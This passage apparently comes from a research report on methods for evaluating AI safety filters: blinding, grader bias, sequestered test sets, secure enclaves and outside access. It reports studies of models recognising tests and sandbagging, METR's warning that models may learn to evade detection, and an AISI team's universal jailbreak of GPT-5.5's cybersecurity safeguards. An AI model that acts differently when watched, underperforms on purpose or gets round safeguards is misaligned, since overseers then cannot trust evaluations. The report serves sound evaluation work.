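These studies all concern quality, not harm, so the size of the bias may be different in a filter test. If every arm uses the same underlying model, a grader that is lenient towards that model is lenient in every arm, and much of the bias will cancel out. The greater danger is a grader that resembles the filter. Suppose the filter is a prompted general model and the evaluator uses the same model to grade the answers. Of the 50 harmful answers in the baseline run, the filter stops 30 and misses 20. The grader flags the same 30 but only 5 of the 20 that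 the filter missed. It counts 35 harmful answers without the filter and 5 with it, which gives a relative effect of 86% when the true figure is 60%.

Blinding can't fix this, because the grader makes the same mistakes whether or not it knows the source. The evaluator needs a grader unrelated to both the filter and the guarded model. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels drawn from several model families. It also makes sense for blinded human experts to grade a random sample, including answers the AI graders consider harmless.

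### Refusals and delays give the arm away

A drug trial can hide the treatment by giving everyone identical pills, but a filter is harder to hide. Testers will soon suspect one if they keep receiving the same stock refusal or see an answer stop halfway through a sentence.

Response times can be just as revealing. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A fast classifier flags conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model then reasons about whether to block the response. If the second stage adds a noticeable delay, a tester could work out which subjects trigger it without being blocked.

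The evaluator can hide much of this by placing a relay, a small program, between the testers and both arms. The relay would:

1. wait for the complete response instead of showing it word by word
2. replace every refusal, from the model or the filter, with the same sentence
3. remove model names, error codes and any technical field that gives the reason for stopping
4. release every response after the same interval, long enough for the slower arm
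5. store the original response and timing for the analysts

Step 2 is difficult because the relay has to recognise refusals in many different wordings. Even a perfect relay can't hide how often refusals occur. If the bare model refuses 60% of a tester's requests and the guarded system refuses 80%, a tester who knows these rates will have a good idea which arm they are testing after 50 requests. Testers who see only one arm and don't know the usual rates will find this much harder to work out.

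Adding a sham filter to the unguarded arm would even out the refusal rates. The sham should consistently block or allow the same text, or a tester could expose it by sending a request twice. But an experienced attacker can still easily spot a sham that blocks harmless questions as readily as dangerous ones. The sham also changes the comparison, because the trial now measures the filter against random blocking instead of no filter.

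Graders are easier to blind than testers because they don't need to see refusals. Software can count every blocked request as "no harmful content delivered". The graders receive only the answers that got through, from all arms in random order, and decide whether each one contains harmful help. They shouldn't see the rest of the conversation, where the tester may have complained about being blocked.

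Some answers will still contain clues to which arm they came from. Medical researchers have the same problem, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which X-rays showed the ceramic material of the experimental treatment. A half-finished answer similarly suggests that an output filter interrupted it. The evaluator could cut short some answers from the other arm at similar points, but that would remove harmful content that users would have received. I would leave the answers unchanged and report how many were incomplete.

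### Checking whether the blinding worked

The simplest check is to ask testers which arm they think they are in, with "don't know" as an option. For each arm, a version of what statisticians call Bang's blinding index is:

- index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all testers in the arm

An index of 1 means that everyone guessed correctly, and 0 is what random guessing would give on average. Suppose that 100 testers in each arm answer as follows:

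| Actual arm | Guess "filter on" | Guess "filter off" | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on | 60 | 20 | 20 | +0.40 |
| Filter off | 55 | 25 | 20 | −0.30 |

Testers in both arms gave nearly the same answers, so most of them simply expected a filter, although the first row alone would suggest that the blinding had failed. If the second row had been 20, 60 and 20, both indices would be +0.40, and the testers would evidently have known something about which arm they were in.

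A tester who has extracted a full set of forbidden answers by the end of the trial will probably guess from that result that there was no filter, even if the blinding held. Asking testers for their guess after the first hour as well, and for their reasons, helps distinguish such guesses from those caused by a leak in the blinding. For example, a reason such as "The refusals always took four seconds" points to a fault in the relay.

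Graders can also guess the arm for a sample of answers. For AI graders, the evaluator can train a simple program to predict the arm from the text alone. Chae and colleagues did something similar with their story selections, and their program identified the right model out of ten about half of the time, even though the selections contained no writing by the models. If a program predicts the arm far better than chance, the text contains clues to the arm, though the graders may not have noticed them.

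### When the tested system recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested, and may change its behaviour as a result. Deliberately doing worse on a test is called sandbagging.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that a high score might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly on the main task, showing little sign of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it was aware of being tested in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of samples without the incentive to do badly. The model may have answered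 well partly because it recognised the test, which makes the high score less reassuring.

The scenario itself was an unusual clue, and in some samples GPT-5.5 explicitly named it as a test of sandbagging or deception, so these numbers don't mean that the model recognises half of all tests. Across Apollo's wider set of tests, the rate was 22.1%, up from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex.

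A lower rate isn't necessarily good news either. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found such signs in 16% of samples from the later GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Both figures count only awareness that the model puts into words. The 43% presumably comes from different tests from the 22.1%. METR (2026), which also tests AI models, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may simply have learned to evade detection.

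Awareness of being tested is not a concern for a keyword list or a small classifier, because the filter calculates its score from the text it receives and gives the same text the same score in a test and in ordinary use. Its test results may still be misleading if the test items are a poor sample of real requests.

The model behind the simple filter may be aware, however, and this affects any test of the whole system. Suppose that in ordinary use the model alone would answer 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, and that a filter lets 40% of those answers through. If the model is more careful during a test and answers only 30, the results change as follows:

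| | Harmful answers, filter off | Harmful answers, filter on | Filter's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Test | 30 | 12 | 18 |

The test overstates the guarded system's safety and understates the filter's usefulness. The relative effect is 60% in both rows only because the example assumes that the filter catches the same share of answers each time.

A filter built on a large model may itself respond to signs that it is being tested, particularly if it reasons before giving a verdict. It might treat a request that looks like a benchmark question as more suspicious than the same request in a natural conversation, or let it through on the grounds that a test harms nobody. None of the results above come from filters, so these are only possibilities to check.

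To check whether a filter behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the evaluator can send each harmful request in two versions, one worded as a real user might write it and one with an added sentence saying that it is a test. If the filter blocks 88% of the first version and 95% of the second, its verdict depends on more than the harm in the request. The evaluator should do the same with harmless requests, since the added sentence might simply make the filter stricter about everything. Finding no difference would be only partly reassuring, because a model may respond to subtler clues, such as a thousand unrelated weapons questions arriving in one afternoon. If the filter writes out its reasoning, the evaluator can also search it for mentions of a test. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning for this purpose, but an outsider without that access would have to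 rely on the filter's verdicts.

### When the provider recognises the evaluator

Even a filter that doesn't detect that it is being tested can treat an evaluator differently, because the provider knows whose account it is. This can happen openly and for good reasons. OpenAI (2026) explained in an August statement on third-party cybersecurity tests that some of them use special configurations with weaker safeguards, to measure what a model can do. Such tests don't measure the safeguards on an ordinary customer's account.

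Evaluators can also receive a misconfigured system by mistake. When the UK's AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5, it found a universal jailbreak, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. But AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The evaluator's behaviour may also change the filter. Anthropic and OpenAI may both move accounts that seem likely to misuse their models to stricter blocking, and OpenAI may also limit those accounts' access or ban them. An evaluator who sends hundreds of harmful requests from one account will look like such a user. If the account moves to stricter blocking after request 200, the remaining requests go to a different system, and the average result is not accurate for either one. Sending the requests in random order keeps this change from favouring one category over another,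 and comparing early and late block rates should reveal it.

A dishonest provider could switch on a stricter filter only for accounts it knows belong to evaluators. Nothing in OpenAI's documents suggests that it does this, but an evaluator who uses only a declared account cannot rule it out for OpenAI or any other provider.

The remedy is to send the same requests from ordinary accounts that the provider can't easily connect to the evaluator. Suppose the filter blocks 372 of 400 harmful requests from the declared account and 340 of the same 400 from an ordinary account. The difference of 8 percentage points is more than three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But two ordinary accounts may also differ, perhaps because one is newer or in another country. The evaluator should therefore use several ordinary accounts and check whether the declared account's block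 rate falls outside their range.

This check also eases a conflict between blinding and the baseline run. The provider usually has to switch the filter off for the evaluator, so it knows which account the evaluator is using. If that account and ordinary accounts give the same results when the filter is on for both, there is less reason to suspect special treatment. Matching results wouldn't prove that the provider ran the baseline honestly, because it could still make the unguarded system look worse than it is.

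### Should expert attackers be blind?

Attackers work by finding out what stops them. If a relay hides whether the model or the filter refused a request, an expert will waste time attacking the wrong layer, and the filter will look stronger than it is. Real attackers can use the stock refusal and the response time to work out which layer refused. OpenAI argues in its playbook that a test should match the adversary, so a claim of robustness against experts requires testing with the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

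In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. They used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to build software that kept the successful pattern in place across turns and after blocks. This would have been far harder if the experts couldn't tell when they had been blocked.

I think the objection is right about these testers, but it gives no reason to unblind anyone else. Graders can still judge the experts' results without knowing which arm they came from, and analysts can still work with coded labels. Hong's laboratory trial combined informed participants with blinded scorers. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 258 medical trials, of which 152 were at least partly open, meaning that some people involved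 knew who was getting which treatment. As the title indicates, few of these open trials used blinded assessors.

If testers know which arm they are in, equal hours and pay aren't enough to keep their effort equal, so the evaluator should also record how much time each person spends attacking. Otherwise a filter could appear to work because the testers who faced it stopped early.

Testers comparing two filters can stay partly blind if the products are labelled only "X" and "Y". They can still know that a filter is active, see every block and learn which layer caused it. The relay then only has to replace wording and timing that would identify the company. *RoboArena* (2025), a system for comparing the programs that control robots, uses a similar approach. Its evaluators choose their own tasks and settings, but they must compare the programs in pairs without knowing which is which. An expert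 attacker could likewise choose tactics freely without being able to go easier on a favourite product.

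## Keeping the test questions from the developer

Blinding testers and graders does not help if the filter's developer has already seen the questions. A test is contaminated when its items, or close copies of them, are in the training data of the system being tested. Suppose a test contains 500 harmful items, 200 of which are in a filter's training data. If the filter catches all 200 of those and misses 30% of the other 300, it misses 90 items in total. Its measured miss rate is then 18%, although it misses 30% of harmful requests that were not in its training data.

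The solution is a sequestered test set, whose items the developer has never seen and can't see during the test, but this is hard to arrange.

### How test items leak

Public datasets are the most obvious source of leaked test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong signs of leaked test items in roughly half of 31 language models. The study used mathematics questions, but safety filters can have the same problem, as WildGuard did in Hu's comparison.

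Private test items can leak during the test itself. The provider's servers receive the evaluator's prompts in readable form, and the provider may store them. Filter tests are especially exposed because a provider's monitoring flags the kind of prompts they contain. If staff review flagged conversations and retrain the filter on them, much of a private test set can enter the training data without anyone deciding to cheat. A slower monitor that checks conversations afterwards may also flag the items the filter missed, and training on those would raise the next score.

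Repeated submissions can inflate a score even if the developer never sees a test item. Trask and colleagues mention a company that tested 27 unpublished versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and then published the top scorer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* identifies the company as Meta. Suppose a filter developer did the same with 27 versions that each miss 20% of harmful requests. On a test with 400 harmful items, each version's measured miss rate would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the 27 would typically show a miss rate of about 16%.

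Feedback on individual errors does more damage. A filter that misses 40 of 200 harmful items has a miss rate of 20%. If the evaluator gives the developer those 40 items and the developer trains on them, the next version may catch all 200 but still miss 20% of other harmful items.

### Public prompts compared with new ones

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable filters for this kind of failure. He gave each filter 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study, and counted how often its verdict was right. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a respectable setting, such as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct, but its accuracy fell by 57.2 percentage points to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest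 drop was 6.5 points, for a version of IBM's Granite Guardian.

However, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A filter that rarely blocks anything gets harmless prompts right and harmful ones wrong, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it had never seen an item from either set. Young's totals allow a comparison of the harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the last two columns cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

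| Filter | Public, all | New, all | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

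The three strongest filters did get much worse. But Llama Guard 3-8B, which had a reported drop of 26 points, caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. The drop for Granite Guardian 3.2-5B also almost disappears. Young's conclusion that every filter got substantially worse is therefore too strong.

Young also suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2-5B may be a better choice against new attacks because its score fell least. That advice is doubtful because the filter got a third of the harmless prompts wrong, and his error analysis implies that more than a third of the harmful ones produced no usable verdict. The filter sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

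Young acknowledges that even the large drops don't prove contamination. Many of the public prompts are blunt, while the new ones are disguised, and Karne found that filters catch blunt wording more easily. The new prompts also used styles that Young expected to succeed. To separate novelty from difficulty, an evaluator could write a new twin for each public item, on the same subject and in the same style, and also test an older filter, finished before the public items appeared. Suppose the older filter catches 85% of the public items and 81% of the twins, while a newer filter catches 92% and 78%. The twins are apparently about 4 points harder, and contamination would be the most likely explanation for the remaining 10 points or so of the newer filter's drop.

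Publication can also make a system look worse than it is. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, found that the language models Qwen 3 and Llama 3 misbehaved more often when given the exact wording of a well-known safety prompt, or a close equivalent of about the same length. They suggest that newer models learn the general rule but also learn peculiar responses to famous wordings. They did not study filters, but a filter trained on public text could have the same problem. Because a famous prompt then no longer fairly represents the requests it stands for, Henselmans and Libert recommend using families of unpublished prompts.

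### Remedies that don't need special hardware

The weakest remedy is to keep the test prompts off the internet. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published 1,200 of the more than 24,000 prompts in its AILuminate safety test, so developers can see what the test looks like without seeing most of it. The other prompts stay hidden only until someone sends them to a provider.

Rotation limits the damage by replacing items after use. According to MINT Research, AILuminate has reserve sets for this purpose. An evaluator with 5,000 items who uses 500 at a time can run ten tests without repeating any. Dividing the items into random batches at the start is best, because a batch written later may be easier or harder, which would make a change in the score difficult to interpret.

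Under a no-logging contract, the provider promises not to store the evaluator's prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says on behalf of Google DeepMind that such safeguards have long kept outside prompts confidential. But the evaluator has to trust the provider, and Trask and colleagues warn that prompts may still leak by accident.

The contract can also change the filter system being tested, because a provider that stores nothing may be unable to move suspicious accounts to stricter blocking. *Auditor in a box* proposes a compromise that lets a company continue its safety monitoring within limits that outsiders can verify.

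One-time submission prevents the developer from learning through the test. The developer submits a single frozen version, receives one overall score and can't try again on the same items. If the filter is downloadable, the evaluator can run it on its own machines without sending the items to the developer. Owners of commercial models are much less willing to share their models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) just to protect a benchmark.

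Evaluators can add a safeguard against their own misconduct by publishing a hash of the test set in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large file from it. If the evaluator later releases the test set, anyone can use the hash to check that the evaluator didn't replace any questions after seeing the results.

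*Hashmarks* uses related methods to test models on sensitive subjects without exposing the correct answers. Hashing the answers alone would be useless for a filter test, because there are only two possible labels, and anyone could hash both and compare the results.

### How a secure enclave works

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory, so one side in a test usually has to trust the other with its secrets. An enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a key that exists only while the enclave is running.

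A remote user also needs to know which program is running inside. Remote attestation provides this information:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip records a hash of each layer of software as it loads.
3. The user sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The random number proves that nobody is reusing an old report.
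4. The user compares the hashes with those of the software they agreed to, and uploads secret material only if they all match.

A matching hash is reassuring only if someone knows what the software does. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source code into exactly the same program, with the same hash. Without reproducible builds, a user can tell that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one.

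*Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including some that exploit indirect clues from the hardware and others that interfere with how it addresses memory. The signed report identifies the software, so users can reject versions with known weaknesses.

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from a cloud company, but a model owner and an evaluator also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues compare this to two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both could inspect a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. After checking that an enclave was running only this program, each could safely enter a balance.

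A model test is more complicated because the code may also contain trade secrets. Under the proposal, each side can hide parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve code it hasn't fully read.

### The pilot of August 2026

Google DeepMind announced two tests of this kind on 27 August 2026, both on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest model in its 2.5 family. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran one test, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other. The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

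The prompts for AVERI's test came from the AILuminate reserve, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

| Material | Who supplied it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
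| Prompts in AVERI's test | MLCommons | AVERI, but not Google DeepMind |
| Answers in AVERI's test | the model | AVERI, but not Google DeepMind |
| Prompts in Singapore's test | Singapore's institute | Singapore's institute, but not Google DeepMind |
| AVERI's findings | AVERI | AVERI and Google |

Trask and colleagues' technical report describes the procedure, which in AVERI's case went roughly like this:

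1. The two sides agreed on the test and started an enclave on a Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 chip. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but gets no other privileges.
2. Each side requested the signed report and checked the enclave's software. In this procedure, the sides can also exchange a dummy model or dummy prompts to make sure that their programs work together.
3. Google supplied the model and the code that runs it, and AVERI supplied the encrypted prompts. Each side had to approve the other's code before anything could run.
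4. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave.
5. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. The pilot is evidence that such a test is possible, but nobody published a safety score, so it isn't evidence that Gemini is safe.

In an earlier trial in 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own. The trial used only five rows of a dataset that OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* names as CAMEL-bio. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the trial gave useful feedback but left the main goal unmet, because neither Anthropic nor the institute had entrusted confidential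 material to the enclave.

The partners call their method "double-blind" because it hides the weights from the evaluator and the prompts from the model owner. Unlike a blinded medical trial, the pilot had no second arm to hide, and AVERI's graders knew whose model they were grading. A filter test could hide the weights and prompts and also blind the graders to the arms. The program in the enclave could run the system with the filter on and off, shuffle the answers, and withhold the record of which answers came from which arm until the graders had finished.

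### What the partners still had to take on trust

The usual argument for an enclave is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer have little reason to conspire against a customer. Here, the cloud company, Google, also owned the model being tested, so it had an interest in the result. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

Trask and colleagues admit two more weaknesses. Making Gemini run entirely on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so neither AVERI's inspection nor the check on approved operations could cover all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system, although its source code is open and someone outside Google had validated the build process.

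The claim that Google couldn't see the prompts therefore depends partly on trusting Google. The enclave still protects well against the most likely problem, which is prompts ending up in ordinary logs and then in training data, but it protects less well against a company determined to cheat. Running the enclave on another company's cloud, with an independent service to verify the attestation, would remove much of the remaining doubt.

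Attestation also doesn't prove that customers use the system being tested. A provider could load an unusually cautious version of its model into the enclave, and the signed report would correctly identify that version even though customers use a different one. The evaluator could check for this by sending the same ordinary prompts, which needn't stay secret, to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the answers.

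The technical report describes the weights, Google's model server and the supporting software but mentions no separate safety filter, so the test presumably measured the model's trained refusals. Adding a filter to the enclave should be feasible, since many filters are smaller than the models they guard. Controls that depend on an account's history would be much harder to include, because a sealed test has no real accounts.

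An enclave could also make the baseline run of a filter test more trustworthy. Evaluators normally have to take the provider's word that it switched off the filter and changed nothing else. If the signed reports covered the model, the filter and all the code, the evaluator could compare the hashes from the two runs and confirm that only the filter had changed.

The computing overhead is under 5%, according to NVIDIA figures that Trask and colleagues cite. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) encourages standards bodies such as ISO to codify technical methods for AI audits, which might spare each new pair of organisations from negotiating everything again. Larger models are another obstacle because they need many chips working together, and the pilot used only one.

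### NIST's sequestered tests

A trusted third party can hold both the test and the model without any special hardware. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started such a programme, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), one group of participants submits private datasets with a task to perform, and another submits models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Participation is voluntary.

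This arrangement requires trust in a government agency instead of a chip and a cloud company. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret. Some companies may find that insufficient for their most valuable models. But the agency posts every submitted system's results with the name of the organisation behind it, which makes it harder to test 27 versions and report only the best.

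AITE doesn't test safety filters yet. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tasks: controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials); checking variants in the human genome (10,000); and recognising public safety events in images (3,000). The only model listed is an unnamed open-source example from autumn 2025. NIST warns against assuming that results on these tasks will carry over to new ones.

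The format would suit a filter test quite well. The public safety task uses a detection cost function, a score that weighs misses against false alarms, much like Hu's formula for comparing filters. A data provider could submit secret harmful and harmless prompts, and NIST could run every filter on them under the same rules. But unless NIST also had the model behind each filter, the results would support only the classification claim.

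### When secret questions are bad questions

Keeping test questions secret also makes labelling mistakes harder to correct. Suppose that a hidden test contains 500 items labelled harmful, but 40 of them are really harmless. A perfect filter would let those 40 through and be given a miss rate of 8%, while a filter that blocked everything would be given 0%. The developer could point out the errors if the test were public, but otherwise it can only say that the score seems wrong, which the developer of a bad filter would also say.

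This worry is plausible. In one of Young's new prompts, someone claims to work for a supplier and asks how to get access to a database. It might be an attempt at fraud, but real suppliers ask such questions too, and a company might reasonably want its filter to allow them. Young reports high agreement between the people who labelled his prompts, which shows that they applied similar standards, but a customer may have different ones. He withheld the detailed prompt templates to prevent misuse, which is understandable but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how many of the labels are debatable.

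*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), argues that evaluators should provide enough information for people to understand and trust their results. The pilot fell well short of this because the public saw neither the questions nor the findings. The pilot was meant to keep the questions secret, but that didn't require withholding the score.

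An evaluator can usually keep the items secret until the test ends and then open them to criticism. From the start, it can publish the definitions of harm, the instructions for writing and labelling items, and a few examples that it won't use. After the test, it can give the developer a random sample of the items to challenge, and retire that sample. If the developer successfully disputes 8 labels in a sample of 100, roughly 8% of the hidden labels may be wrong, though with so small a sample the true share could be from about 4% to 15%.

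The evaluator can publish a batch once the whole batch is retired, and the hash from before the test will prove that these were the questions it used. Items about weapons may be too dangerous to publish even then. The evaluator could instead show them to subject experts who work for neither side, and report how many labels the experts rejected and how the filter's score changes without those items.

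## What can be tested without the developer's help

An evaluator can hide the test questions from a filter's developer and still need that developer's help to run the test. Measuring a filter's effect requires a baseline run without the filter, and if a company has built the filter into a model it hosts, only the company can switch it off. The company decides which outsiders get an unfiltered system and for how long, and it can withdraw that access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models in the summer of 2026, after several tests went wrong, and later resumed them under stricter rules.

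### Four kinds of filter and the baseline each allows

| Filter | What an outsider can run alone | Baseline without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Open filter on an open model | Both, on the evaluator's own machines | Complete |
| Filter sold as a separate service | The service, in front of any available model | Complete for the chosen model |
| Filter built into a hosted model | Only the guarded system | None, though the evaluator can set limits on the effect |
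| Filter that depends on user history | The guarded system, from new accounts | None, though the evaluator can compare accounts |

An open filter on an open model is the easiest to test. Karne and the researchers who tested WildGuard could remove a filter or change its threshold without anyone's permission. The main limitation is that a company using the same filter may have chosen a different threshold or version.

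If a company sells its filter as a separate service, the evaluator can place it in front of a model and get the baseline by running the same model without it. The filter's effect depends on how much the model already refuses, so it is worth testing with one cautious model and one permissive model. The company still receives the prompts and can update the filter during the test.

An outsider can only put upper and lower limits on the effect of a built-in filter. Suppose a guarded system gives 20 harmful answers to 1,000 harmful requests and refuses the other 980, and the provider's technical signals show that 300 of those refusals came from the filter. The filter's effect is zero if the model would have refused all 300 requests anyway, and 30 percentage points if it would have given a harmful answer to every one. Without the signals, the upper limit would be 98 points, which is too high to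 be useful. Answers that stop halfway can narrow the range because the model had evidently begun to answer, although some of those answers might have been harmless.

Evaluators can also find rough substitutes for the missing baseline. If a hosted model's weights are public, the evaluator can run the model separately and compare its answers with those from the hosted service. The difference includes the effect of the filter, but also of any hidden instructions or change of version. An organisation that Anthropic gives access to Mythos could compare it with Fable, which has the same underlying model. This would measure the combined effect of all the safeguards that differ between them, and Anthropic would still decide who could run the comparison.

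An outsider can compare whole guarded systems without any baseline. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to reliably break the safeguards differed by more than a hundredfold. That helps someone choosing between the four systems, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from filters.

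Filters that depend on user history are the hardest to test. Testers can open new accounts and randomly assign each one a history. They might use half the accounts for two weeks of ordinary work, and the other half for ordinary work plus borderline questions. They then send the same test requests from every account. The difference in block rates measures the effect of the history, but not what would happen without the filter.

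Such a test needs many accounts, because one decision about an account can affect every request it sends. A standard formula gives the number of independent requests that would be equally informative:

- effective sample size = total requests / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of requests per account, and ρ measures how strongly results within an account are correlated. If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 requests from 10 accounts give only as much information as about 92 independent requests, while 1,000 requests from 100 accounts give as much as about 526. But opening 100 accounts may break the provider's rules, and the provider can easily link accounts that all send the same requests.

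### What each level of access adds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators, called AL1, AL2 and AL3. It covers access to the model, information about it and time. The table shows the parts most relevant to a filter test.

| Access | What it adds to a filter test | Proposed level |
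|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Harm rate and refusals of the guarded system | Below AL1, if limited to the public product |
| Filter off | The baseline run, and so the filter's effect | AL1 |
| Filter decisions and scores | Which layer stopped a request, and how close the decision was | AL2 |
| Filter internals | Tests of the filter by itself, and attacks that exploit its inner workings | AL3 |

Charnock and colleagues place switching a filter off at a lower access level (AL1) than seeing its decisions, because they mainly want to find out what a model can do and a filter gets in the way of that. AL1 also includes a helpful-only model, so an evaluator with this access could run the full two-by-two design, with model refusals and the filter each on or off.

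Charnock and colleagues link the access levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign voluntarily. The code calls for signatories to give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest protections, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators probably need the same access for a full risk assessment before release. This reading is sensible, but they acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation, so an evaluator can't treat AL1 as an entitlement.

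For a filter test, the filter's decisions and scores are more valuable than their place at AL2 suggests. Suppose the provider runs the filter during the baseline run without letting it block anything, and gives the evaluator its decision on each request and answer. If the model gives 50 harmful answers and the filter would have blocked 30 of them, that single run shows the filter's effect, without the noise of the model answering differently in a second run. This method works for single requests but not for long conversations, where a real block would change what the user asks next. With scores, the evaluator can also work out what would have happened at other thresholds, and so compare filters at the same false alarm rate.

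Internal access carries the greatest risk, because a leak could show attackers exactly how to get past the filter. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators temporary accounts, recording everything they do, and limiting their access to what the task requires. Such arrangements are already possible for some testers. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, test several versions of their safeguards, and gave them details such as classifier scores.

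Even those evaluators have little time. The EU code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator might find an obvious weakness but would struggle to repeat failed runs or design new tests.

### Terms of service, bans and legal protection

Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a filter test consists largely of such attempts, so the provider can close the evaluator's account before the test ends. An evaluator should record how many requests each account sent before a ban and report bans separately from the filter's results. Bans help protect the whole system, but they are weak evidence of how well the filter classifies requests.

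Some companies offer an approved route for outside testing. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a model so they can look for universal jailbreaks that defeat the company's classifiers. This is useful, but it doesn't require a baseline or any harmless requests.

Disclosure rules can make it awkward to publish the results of an independent test. On HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report security flaws, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it has confirmed in writing that they may. A delay makes sense for a working attack that strangers could copy, but it is much harder to justify for an average miss rate, which gives an attacker almost nothing to use. The company's separate *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical flaws in its information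 systems, such as misconfigurations, and a study of how often a classifier misses harmful requests doesn't fit easily under it.

In 2024, a group of researchers proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would promise not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because a company can close an account immediately, without going to court.

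Companies that sign the EU code agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators they admit for monitoring after release, as long as the evaluators meet conditions on matters such as user data and disclosure. The companies also agree not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. But signing is voluntary, and a researcher who uses an ordinary account without the company's approval can't count on the same protection.

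Government institutes don't have a general right of access either. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion.

### Testing with safeguards on and with filters off

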